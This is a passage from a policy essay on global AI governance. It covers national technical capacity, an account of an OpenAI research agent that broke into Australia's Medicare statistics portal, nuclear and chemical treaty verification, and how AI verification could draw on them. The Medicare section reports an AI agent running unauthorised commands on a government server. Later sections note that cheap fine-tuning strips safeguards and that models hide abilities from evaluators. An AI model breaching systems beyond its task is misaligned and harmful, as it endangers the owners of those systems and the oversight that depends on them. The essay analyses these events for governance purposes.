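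A government may also fail to notice a violation, even on its own computers.

Expertise also affects bargaining with suppliers. Suppose a health ministry pays $10 million a year for a foreign company's model, and the company raises the price to $14 million. The ministry could switch to an open-weight model that would take $9 million a year to run. If its own engineers can make the switch for $6 million, the ministry recovers the cost in a little over a year, and the company has to take the ministry's threat to leave seriously. If the ministry has to hire outsiders for $30 million, recovering the cost takes six years. In either case, the ministry also needs somebody who can keep the model running.

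However, countries can also draw bargaining power from sources other than engineers. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, Australia refused to give OpenAI and Anthropic copyright exemptions for training their models and required them to negotiate licences with local rights holders. Australia relied on its law and its market to do this, and a country with equally good lawyers but fewer customers might have got less.

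### Dependence on systems that states cannot inspect

The panel found that most countries cannot assess frontier models, and concluded that most UN member states depend on AI systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local conditions. It added that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in the technology and adjust their rules.

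This finding is the broad consensus of 40 experts rather than the result of a country-by-country test, so the report cannot show how many states fall short or by how much. The finding also combines two problems. Some governments have no one who could audit a model. Others have capable auditors, but the developer will not let them examine the model. Training more people would solve only the first problem, and a right of access would solve only the second.

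Training may not build national expertise if the people trained then leave. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, and note that large technology companies in rich countries offer salaries and resources that employers elsewhere struggle to match. The panel observes that the usual measures of capacity count investments, training programmes and institutions. A government could therefore report 500 graduates of an AI course even if few of them still worked in the country.

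### The Medicare portal

Australia is among the better-equipped countries. It has a signals intelligence agency and an AI safety institute, and it helped found the international network of such institutes. Yet in 2026 it learned from an American company's email that one of the company's AI agents had broken into a government website.

The website published statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament, an internal OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it found a way to run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI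 said it found no evidence of access to patient records. Some reports date the breach to 18 June, the date in California at the time.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach. It used an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff noticed the message about 36 hours later. OpenAI had at least one earlier chance to raise the matter in person. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the government received formal notice.

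Australia could probably have found the flaw in the portal by itself. The agency's staff began checking OpenAI's claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed it the next day with help from penetration testers, who try to break into systems to find weaknesses. Confirming a flaw that someone has described is much easier than discovering one, though, and the portal was an old system. Australia had the necessary skills, but apparently nobody had used them to find this flaw.

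It is less clear whether Australia could have noticed the break-in on its own. The agency later reviewed its logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described, so the server had kept some record of the break-in. That record may or may not have been detailed enough to raise an alarm in June. The blog Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government published a review's 18 recommendations but not its findings. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

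Australia could hardly have established the cause alone. Logs might show suspicious commands and the network address they came from, but OpenAI held the agent's instructions and the record of its steps. Without that record, investigators might have taken the agent for a human hacker. They also could not have seen that the incident was part of a pattern. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was using about 7,000 chips to search some 50 petabytes of data for more, at a cost of over $500,000 a day.

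Australia's expertise let it check the company's account within days of reading the email. A government without penetration testers would have had to believe the message, ignore it or pay someone else to investigate. But expertise also has to reach the people handling the incident. When a member of the minister's staff asked on 19 September, nine days after the email, Services Australia had not consulted the country's AI Safety Institute.

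Kwon apologised and said OpenAI would in future notify victims even before it had all the facts. OpenAI reported another break-in, in New South Wales, within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The faster notice came from OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, not from better detection in Australia.

The Australian government now wants a legal right to such information. It accepted all 18 recommendations in November, and Computertrends describes plans, not yet law, for compulsory reporting and for a regulator that could evaluate models independently and impose penalties. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review recommends that officials consider reporting requirements but does not create a duty to report.

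The Australian case supports the claim that governments depend on developers for information, but it does not show that national expertise would end that dependence. Australia had more expertise than most countries but still needed OpenAI to tell it what had happened.

### What counts of participation leave out

Okolo and Raji use the term Global Majority for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced economic and social marginalisation. They argue that unequal education, infrastructure and access to decisions create a cycle of dependence and exclusion. Influential frameworks, including the EU AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are spreading without including most of these countries. Most are also underrepresented at leading AI research conferences. By July 2025, about 13 African countries had published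 AI strategies or draft policies. According to the United Nations panel, less than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

These numbers are good evidence that many countries are absent from research and from particular forums. They and the count of 118 states outside seven initiatives are weaker evidence that those countries lack influence. States often negotiate in blocs, so a country can affect a text without sending its own specialist. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the United Nations. An attendance list could show most of those countries as having no AI negotiator. It could also count a country as taking part when its delegate only read out a prepared statement.

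In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told Goldberg in an interview that 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September 2026, up from nearly 50 the year before and three in 2017. National expertise can hardly have grown that fast, so leaders can evidently raise the subject without it, although a speech does not necessarily change policy.

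Influence would be easier to judge by tracing who proposed each provision of a text and what happened to it. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, introduced by China, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, a priority for many developing countries. These countries got their subject onto the agenda, but China is one of the two leading AI powers, so the resolution does not show what they could have achieved if both powers had opposed them.

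Such tracing would still not show whether expertise caused the difference. To test that, a researcher would need to compare states of similar wealth and size but different expertise, and see whether the better-staffed ones won more changes. Counts of members, strategies and conference papers cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of money.

### Small states that shaped treaties

Some states have shaped treaties on subjects in which they had little technical power. Ireland had no nuclear weapons when it began campaigning at the United Nations in 1958 against their spread. In 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement, which led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. But Ireland had more influence over whether there would be a treaty than over how it would work, because the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the drafts it was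 based on. Mexico and other states without nuclear weapons then won additions to those drafts, including a commitment to negotiate on disarmament.

Small island states have had a longer and deeper influence on climate agreements. They formed the Alliance of Small Island States in 1990. Four years later, Trinidad and Tobago submitted the first draft of a protocol to limit emissions on the alliance's behalf. It would have required rich countries to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2005. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required much less, about 5% on average by 2008–2012. The alliance also campaigned to limit global warming to 1.5°C. The 2015 Paris Agreement included that limit as a goal to pursue, alongside the firmer goal of staying well below 2°C.

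The islands relied partly on procedure. Climate conferences decide by consensus, so a determined group can hold up a text, and dozens of states acting together are harder to overrule than one. The islands also had moral authority, because rising seas threatened their territory and they had done little to cause the problem. But they had to be in the room to use this influence. In Dubai in 2023, the conference president declared the main decision adopted before the alliance's negotiators had returned.

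Much of the small island states' expertise in climate negotiations was borrowed. Lawyers from the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development, a London organisation, advised the Alliance of Small Island States and sat on its members' delegations. Climate Analytics, a research group founded in Berlin, later supplied scientific support. The islands could also cite the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gave every government the same published science. Their experience counts against the claim that expertise has to be national, though they still needed negotiators who could choose good advisers and use their advice.

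Negotiators on AI governance could copy some of this by forming blocs, hiring outside advisers and citing the Scientific Panel. Barbados has already brought people together by co-hosting the November summit with the United Nations. Gill said the summit was not meant to negotiate formal rules, so it is an example of agenda-setting rather than influence over a treaty.

The comparison with climate negotiations fails partly because evidence about frontier AI is harder to obtain. Scientists anywhere can measure carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use, but companies own much of the evidence about frontier AI, and borrowed experts would need permission to see it. Control over procedure also works only while the main powers negotiate in the same forum, and the United States and China already have their own channel.

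Even in climate talks, influence over the wording of agreements has brought limited influence over what governments do. Global emissions kept rising after the Paris Agreement, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than the pre-industrial average. In 1991, Vanuatu proposed a scheme to compensate island states for rising seas, but governments did not agree to create a fund for climate damage until 2022.

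### How much expertise is enough

The Scientific Panel addressed national capacity in a brief published in November 2026, just before the Barbados summit. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) summarises the options the brief gives countries, which are to use existing AI systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build their own. The panel advises governments to choose according to the problem, their resources and their priorities. Every option also requires data, suitable computing power, skills and working institutions.

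The cheaper routes can still be useful. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that task-specific systems have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. The panel's July report describes AI screening of more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening saved thousands from preventable blindness, but it worked alongside an existing care network that gave patients follow-up treatment.

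The November brief also found that developers can adapt language models at modest cost by combining open models, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. The panel thinks data and its governance have the highest reuse value, although they attract the least investment. For instance, a collection of medical conversations in Wolof could help adapt one model this year and test another next year.

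The panel suggests that countries taking these routes can avoid many of AI's risks. That is plausible for risks from the systems a country chooses to use, but it does not cover systems that others run. Services Australia had not deployed the agent that broke into its portal, and a country with no AI of its own could suffer the same kind of intrusion. The skills also differ, since an engineer who adapts a model for farmers learns a great deal about AI but not necessarily how to tell whether a foreign training run stayed below a treaty limit.

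Evaluation in local languages is more directly useful for governance. The brief reports large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages, and finds that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them. According to the panel's July report, machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned smallpox into syphilis and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. Developers who do not speak the language could easily miss such errors. The brief recommends writing test questions with native speakers so countries can check how systems perform in their own languages and circumstances.

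A test like this can be small. Suppose health officials write 500 questions and put them to a medical chatbot in English and in Tigrinya. Doctors judge 10 of the English answers (2%) and 50 of the Tigrinya answers (10%) dangerous. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.5 percentage points. The 8-point gap is more than five times that, which is strong evidence of a real problem. The ministry could take the result to the developer or to the Global Dialogue, and governments with far larger AI institutes might have no comparable evidence.

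Partnership on AI's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026) suggests how developing economies can set priorities in AI assurance, the work of checking whether AI systems and the organisations behind them deserve trust. It recommends identifying which tools work everywhere and which need substantial local adaptation, and starting with high-impact uses and easier tasks, such as assurance of organisations. It also recommends that countries cooperate, including by pooling resources.

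How much expertise a state needs therefore depends on what it wants to do. To take part in drafting, it needs at least a few people who can read a technical text, ask awkward questions and recognise good outside advice. To protect its own systems, it needs security staff who look for intrusions and a clear rule about whom they tell. For the chatbot test, it needs doctors, native speakers and someone who understands sampling, but no more access than an ordinary customer has. To check a developer's account of a training run, even a large team of specialists needs access that the developer or its government can refuse.

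## Whether states can trust checks they cannot carry out themselves

Under any AI agreement with wide membership, most governments would have to accept or reject inspection findings they could not reproduce. They already do this under the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Few members could find a hidden enrichment plant abroad or identify a nerve agent in a blood sample, yet they vote on reports about both. Whether those reports deserved trust has depended on how much the inspectors could see and whether anyone else could check their work.

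### The IAEA's board and its inspectors

The IAEA checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It has its own inspectors and laboratories, but also relies on members with large nuclear industries for specialists, extra laboratory work and, sometimes, intelligence.

Every IAEA member has a vote in the annual General Conference, but a 35-seat Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its commitments. Under the statute, the outgoing board appoints the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". It also appoints the most advanced member from any of the statute's eight regions not represented among those ten. In practice, these appointments fill 13 seats. The General Conference elects the other 22, mostly by regional quota. Each board member has one vote and a simple majority settles most questions, so the 13 cannot outvote the rest. But the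 board can reappoint them every year without limit, while elected members serve two years and cannot immediately run again for the same kind of seat.

States objected to reserved seats from the start. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the argument through the agency's archives. In 1956 India warned that a board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation". Egypt wanted states that claimed to be advanced in atomic energy to prove it. Belgium, then a major producer of uranium, replied that there would be no agency without the producers. In 1962, after elections had again left Africa without an elected seat, Ghana and Tunisia attended board meetings as non-voting observers, which some members called "second-class membership".

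The arrangement has also been very hard to change. In 1999 the General Conference approved a larger board of 43, but the amendment takes effect only after two-thirds of the members formally accept it. By 2025, 68 members had accepted it out of the 120 needed, a threshold that had risen from 96 in 2007 because more states had joined. The amendment also requires a list assigning every member to a region, which does not exist. Mayhew counts 12 states that belong to no regional group and therefore cannot stand for election. Kazakhstan spent three decades in that position before the Far East group admitted it. If an AI agency reserved seats for today's capable states, its other members might find that arrangement just as hard to change.

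Members outside the board also see less of the evidence. The agency's standard inspection agreement allows it to give detailed inspection information to the board but requires it to keep that information from other states. Most members therefore receive conclusions rather than measurements. They rely instead on rules about the people who draw those conclusions. Staff may not take instructions from any government, and the agency must hire for competence first and geographical breadth second. Inspectors report a suspected breach to the director general, who must pass the report to the board. If the board finds a breach, it must inform all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

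### Iraq before 1991 and in 2003

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, counted the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectors' count was correct, but their job was to compare material with declarations, and the agency hardly ever searched for anything a state had not declared.

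Powerful states did little better with their own intelligence. When the American-led bombing of Iraq began in January 1991, the target list contained two nuclear sites, according to the US Air Force's later survey of the air war. Inspectors eventually found more than 20. To do so, they needed both the far wider access that the Security Council had given them after Iraq's defeat and the satellite images and defector's information that governments passed to them. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying away enrichment equipment.

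In 2003 IAEA inspectors were right about Iraq's nuclear programme when the agency's most capable member, the United States, was wrong. The American government said that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, and pointed to aluminium tubes that it thought were for enrichment centrifuges and to reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived weapons programme. The tubes were probably for rockets. The agency had also compared the format, contents and signatures of documents describing a uranium deal with Niger against genuine correspondence, and established that the documents were forged.

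Vice President Dick Cheney said on 16 March that he thought ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began four days later. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

The finding was still useful to governments that could not investigate Iraq themselves. Chile and Mexico, then elected members of the Security Council, resisted American pressure to support a resolution authorising force, and they could base their position on the inspectors' report rather than on Iraq's word. The sponsors withdrew the resolution without a vote. An independent verifier can therefore help small states decide what to believe, even if it cannot stop a powerful state from acting.

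The International Atomic Energy Agency did much better in Iraq in 2003 than in the 1980s, mainly because its inspectors could go almost anywhere and already knew the Iraqi programme from years of inspections. An AI verifier that could visit only declared data centres would be as limited as the agency's inspectors were at Tuwaitha in the 1980s.

### Seismic data for every signatory

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, gives its members much more of the evidence. CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna building the treaty's verification system, counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. But the treaty is not in force, because 44 named states with nuclear technology must all ratify it first and nine have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

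The monitoring system works anyway. It is designed to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations at the end of 2025, along with 14 laboratories that could analyse radioactive particles. A data centre in Vienna collects the measurements and sends signatories the raw and analysed data. Within hours of a suspected explosion, every signatory receives an estimate of its place, time, depth and size. The treaty leaves each state to judge for itself whether the event was a nuclear test.

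A right to data is of little use to a government that cannot interpret it. According to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), about 2,000 authorised users in 153 states had access to the organisation's data in August 2025. The other 34 signatories had no access, and some states with access made little use of it. The organisation has trained more than 12,700 station operators and technical staff since 1999. Its free software package, "NDC in a box" ("NDC" stands for national data centre), lets a small team examine the measurements and add readings from local stations. Since 2022 the organisation has helped 17 states set up or revive national data centres, including Somalia and Latvia in 2025, and has given computer equipment to 19.

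The most capable members still supply much of the technology. The United States has donated analysis software that the Vienna centre is building its new system on, and Norway and France have contributed other programs. This gives them some influence over how the centre turns vibrations into a list of events. But other members can examine the tools. Experts from 25 national centres tested the American software designed for analysts, and a team nominated by Australia, Bolivia, Egypt, Italy, Mauritania and Spain evaluated a large trial of the data centre's functions.

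The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. Analysts located the 2006 explosion to within an area of 880 square kilometres and the 2017 explosion to within 109, partly because the network had grown and partly because the later explosion was larger. These detections are good evidence that the equipment works, but they show little about how members would settle a dispute, since North Korea announced the tests.

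In August 1997, when the international network for detecting nuclear tests was still a prototype, American officials suspected that Russia had set off a nuclear explosion at its Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists in several countries examined recordings from stations in the region and placed the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the site. By November the American government had accepted that it was not a nuclear test. Instruments that neither Washington nor Moscow controlled had recorded the event, so outsiders could correct the mistake without anyone's permission.

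If the recordings had been ambiguous, the next step would have been an inspection of the site. The organisation keeps a roster of about 240 trained inspectors, but they cannot inspect anything until the treaty enters into force. Even then, 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's executive council would have to approve each inspection.

A lack of money can also limit shared monitoring. The organisation has a budget of about $130 million a year and has received more than $3 billion since 1997, but host countries must pay to maintain the 120 auxiliary seismic stations, and many poorer hosts struggle to do so. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped keep some of these stations running.

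### Chemical samples and designated laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states, cannot share its evidence freely because a sample of a nerve agent is dangerous and soon used up. Instead, when inspectors send a sample away for analysis, at least two laboratories designated by the OPCW must examine it. The inspected state may keep a portion to test for itself.

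Each laboratory also receives control samples, some clean and some containing chemicals that the OPCW has added, without being told which is which. If a laboratory finds a chemical in a clean sample or misses one that was added, the OPCW knows that its results are unreliable. To remain in the network, laboratories must keep passing proficiency tests that work in much the same way.

The network has roughly 30 laboratories, though the number changes as laboratories pass or fail. Most are in Europe and Asia, and Africa and Latin America long had none. Members in those regions are protected by having laboratories in rival countries check the same material. China and Russia have designated laboratories, as do the United States and its allies.

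Russia challenged this procedure in 2018, after a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. A British laboratory had identified the poison, and Britain asked the OPCW to check the result. The organisation's team collected its own blood and environmental samples, and its designated laboratories confirmed the British identification. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, a different agent. The OPCW replied that its own staff had put a chemical used to make BZ in a control sample. A government with no chemists could follow that explanation, because the organisation had already been using control samples for years.

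The analysis identified the poison but not who had used it. An attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018 led to a longer dispute. The OPCW reported in 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Leaked papers then showed that an engineer who had worked for the organisation doubted that the gas cylinders had fallen from aircraft. Russia and Syria took up his objections. The OPCW stood by its report, and in 2023 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force. Sending samples to more laboratories would not have ended this dispute, because it was about how to interpret damage to a roof.

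### The UK–Norway warhead trials

Sometimes inspectors must not see the evidence. If a nuclear-armed state promises to dismantle a warhead, other countries will want to know that the object in the container is a warhead. But measurements of a warhead can reveal how to build it, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others build one. In 2007 the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began to study how a state without nuclear weapons could take part in such a check.

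Their solution was an information barrier, a measuring device that does not reveal its measurements. The host puts a closed container in front of a radiation detector. Plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, and the detector counts how many arrive at each energy. A small computer in the same sealed box checks the pattern against a test that both sides agreed on in advance, such as whether the container holds weapons-grade plutonium. The box then shows a green or red light and discards the measurements. The inspector learns whether the container passed, but not how much plutonium it holds or in what shape.

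The inspectors may fear that the host has rigged the box to show green, and the host may fear that the inspectors have hidden a recorder in it. British and Norwegian scientists therefore designed it together from simple parts that both sides could examine. Random selection adds further protection. For example, the host could supply ten identical boxes, and the inspectors could pick one at random for the measurement and take the other nine apart. If the host had rigged one box, there would be a nine in ten chance that the inspectors would dismantle it. If it had rigged all ten, the inspectors would have nine chances to notice the tampering.

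In 2009 Britain and Norway rehearsed the full dismantlement of a nuclear weapon in Norway. They swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host and British officials the inspectors, and used radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. A second exercise followed in Britain in 2010. The trials found that a host could let foreign inspectors into a sensitive site under escort without revealing its secrets, and that a state without nuclear weapons could help design the equipment as well as use it.

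The two countries left some problems unsolved. A green light shows that a container holds the right kind of plutonium but not that it holds a warhead, so inspectors would also need evidence of where the object came from. Neither country found a way to be certain that nobody had altered a box after inspectors last examined it. The two countries are also close allies, and neither was trying to cheat.

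### Sharing raw data about AI

The test-ban system comes closest to letting states check a finding for themselves, mainly because its raw data are safe to share. A seismic record can reveal a nuclear explosion without teaching anyone how to cause one. With AI, the most informative evidence is often the model itself. A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, and the owner cannot take the copy back once it is shared. If inspectors sent the weights to 193 governments so that each could check a test result, every government would also have the model.

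An agency could still share some evidence about AI with all members. It could buy satellite images of every known site above 10 megawatts and distribute them with software for estimating computing power from the cooling equipment. It could also share chip records, with the owners' consent. A small team in Nairobi or Montevideo could then repeat part of the analysis, much as it could with the Vienna data, but it could not check what the chips were computing.

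AI would need its own information barrier for the secret evidence. The confidential computing that Britain's AI Security Institute has helped to test works on the same principle. But the British and Norwegian scientists could trust their box because it was simple enough to take apart and understand. An advanced AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and few laboratories could examine one closely enough to rule out a hidden flaw. A member without such a laboratory would have to trust the chip's manufacturer as well as the inspectors.

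### Duplicate analysis of models

Duplicate analysis would be easier in one respect for AI than for chemicals. Two institutes can test identical copies of a model and use a digital fingerprint to confirm that the copies match, whereas two laboratories never receive exactly the same drop of blood. The tests also leave the model intact, so a third institute could repeat them a year later if the developer had kept the file and still allowed access.

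The benefit of using two institutes depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose each has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that both clear it is 0.25%. If both use the same test questions and the model has memorised the answers, they will fail together and the chance stays at 5%. Because software is easy to copy, institutes will be tempted to share one set of tests, which saves money but removes much of the reason for having two institutes. An agency could require each institute to write some of its own questions.

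The agency could also adopt the OPCW's practice of using control samples. It would send each institute the model under investigation, along with one model it had trained to hide a particular ability and another without that ability. An institute that missed the hidden ability would lose its designation. Even a government that did not understand the tests could see which institutes had passed.

Repeating part of a training run is harder to distribute among many states because most of the laboratories able to do it would be in a few capable ones. The regional imbalance would therefore be more severe than the OPCW's. Other members could have some confidence in a result if American and Chinese laboratories agreed on it, as with American and Russian chemists.

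### Mixed staff and ageing methods

When a verification body's staff and inspectors come from many countries, they can see how it reaches its conclusions, and it is harder for one government to direct the work. The CTBTO had 340 staff from 92 countries in July 2025. Its inspectors and trainees come from 74 states. Those on the roster must pass two timed tests in each refresher cycle to regain active status.

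Such a programme suits a subject that changes slowly. An engineer who learned to read seismic records in 1999 can still do so, because earthquakes and explosions behave as they did then. The organisation began the current phase of rebuilding its analysis software in 2018 and was still working on it in 2026, without losing the ability to detect a nuclear test. An AI evaluator who was away for those eight years would have missed almost the whole history of large language models. New models can make a test obsolete within months, so an AI agency would have to keep rewriting its courses, and a member's staff would soon have outdated skills if they were trained only once.

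Hiring staff from many states also gives most members little insight if specialists from a few capable states still decide the hard cases. The Norwegian scientists gained more from helping to design the information barrier than they would have from only seeing its results. Members of an AI agency could benefit similarly by helping to write tests and inspection software before any dispute arises.

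### The right to object

All these systems let states object, but this right is often most useful to the state under inspection. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a government can reject an individual inspector, and the agency must propose another. The agency's board can step in only if repeated refusals impede inspections. Members can take disputes over the statute to the International Court of Justice, which usually takes years to decide a case.

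Chemical weapons inspections have a stronger rule in favour of the accuser. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Yet in more than 25 years no government used this right. An accuser may fear embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, or that the other state would demand an inspection in return. A small state that depended on the suspect for trade or chips would have even more reason to hesitate.

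The most practical right for a government without specialists would be the right to demand a second analysis from an institute of its choice, without having to prove the first one wrong. The agency could pay for a limited number of requests each year, so that poor members could afford them and no member could stall inspections with repeated objections.

Such a right would need short deadlines. If a training run takes three months and the agency takes six to settle an objection filed at the start, the developer will have had a finished model for three months before the ruling, and may already have copied it to data centres in several countries. Nuclear inspectors can also arrive late, but enriched uranium is a physical substance that they can still weigh, seal and remove.

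### Where the comparisons fail

Fujimoto and Benz, following an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, list three differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons require large physical facilities, whereas AI is digital and can advance in small laboratories. Nuclear weapons also evolved over decades, so negotiators had more time before their agreements went out of date.

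Who owns the secrets affects all the conditions for trust. In the UK–Norway trials, the government that wanted to reassure others also owned the secrets. An American president who wanted to reassure Brazil about a training run would have to expose a company's secrets, and the company might care more about keeping its methods from competitors than about reassuring Brazil.

The equipment for frontier training is in one respect easier to trace than nuclear equipment, which makes the contrast between physical and digital less clear-cut. Belfield notes that each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Nuclear safeguards are therefore a fairly good model for a limit on chips or large training runs.

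A limit on what a finished AI system can do is hard to check because nobody can yet measure how dangerous a system is. Researchers hope to change that by studying the internal workings of AI systems, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that this research cannot yet produce evidence that experts in general would accept. Mixed staff and duplicate tests can show that the evaluators followed their procedure honestly, but they cannot make up for a procedure that measures the wrong thing.

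The bodies described here also exist because their founders thought verification was possible. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons created no inspectors, and an attempt to add them failed in 2001. Pathogens are small, easy to copy and useful to legitimate companies that guard their secrets. Finished AI models share all three properties, so this treaty may be as relevant a precedent as those that provide for verification.

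## Whether an agreement works without every state

Even inspectors whom every government trusts can visit only the states that admit them, so a state that never joined might defeat an agreement. The size of this danger depends on what non-members can do, and the economics of public goods offers a way to analyse it.

A public good benefits everyone once it exists, including people who did nothing to provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available was the sum of all contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount available equals the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule it equals the largest.

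Suppose three towns on a flat island build sea walls 4, 4 and 1 metres high. Water that gets in anywhere floods all three towns, so the island is safe only from surges of up to 1 metre, and raising the two higher walls would not help. If the towns were instead looking for a cure for a disease and agreed to share it, only one of them would need to find it.

The economist Scott Barrett applied these ideas to states in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*. Anomaly (2009) gives some of Barrett's examples in a review with the same title. One country with the right technology could deflect an asteroid for everyone, but eradicating polio requires every country's cooperation. Slowing climate change falls in between, because it requires the cooperation of most large emitters but could succeed without a small one such as Monaco.

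Hirshleifer concluded that people have less reason to leave the work to others in weakest-link problems, even though a single failure ruins the result. The town with the 1-metre wall gains nothing from its neighbours' walls unless it raises its own, whereas each town looking for a cure can save money by waiting for another to find it. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* with people who contributed one after another, and the results strongly supported the theory.

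This conclusion assumes that every state wants the agreement to work and can do its part. Some countries could not eliminate smallpox by themselves, as Barrett (2007) notes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, so eradication depended on help from others. Raising the money was difficult even though the benefits exceeded the costs by more than 400 to one. With AI, a state might also want the agreement to fail because it expects a forbidden model to give it a military advantage.

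### Training frontier models and misusing released ones

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) finds all three rules in AI safety. A breakthrough in making AI systems reliable could be a best-shot good, since one laboratory's discovery might protect everyone. Shared safety standards need effort from many countries, because developers could otherwise move to places with lighter regulation. Basic monitoring follows the weakest-link rule, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone.

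A limit on dangerous training runs is a weakest-link problem too, since one forbidden run could produce the system the limit was meant to prevent. But a state can break the limit only if somebody there has enough computing power, so the number of states an agreement needs depends on how many chips a forbidden run takes.

Misuse of a model that is already public involves many more states. Anyone with a suitable computer can run an open-weight model, and a criminal in one country can use it against a hospital in another. Every government would have to police its own territory, and criminals could work from wherever the police were least effective. A few developers still decide whether to release such a model, but once they release it, no agreement can recall the copies.

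A developer's safeguards do not solve this problem. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites experiments in which researchers undermined a model's safeguards by retraining it on as few as ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. This retraining takes far too little computing to reach any limit on training runs. The method worked on OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as on Meta's open-weight Llama 2, and Gomes concludes that restricting open-weight models would leave the underlying weakness in place. However, OpenAI can screen retraining requests and close an abuser's account, while Meta has no control over a copy that someone has downloaded.

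Defence against misuse combines the best-shot and weakest-link rules. One company can find a software flaw and publish a fix for the whole world, but the fix protects a hospital only if the hospital installs it.

### Why a few states might be enough

The main argument for a small agreement is that a few states control the supply of chips. They can withhold chips from any other state, so an agreement among them could restrain countries that never signed it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) gives the global supply chain as one reason why domestic rules are not enough and verification will probably need international cooperation. This reason supports including states that are important to the supply chain, such as Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, but it does not show that an agreement needs states that are not, such as Uruguay.

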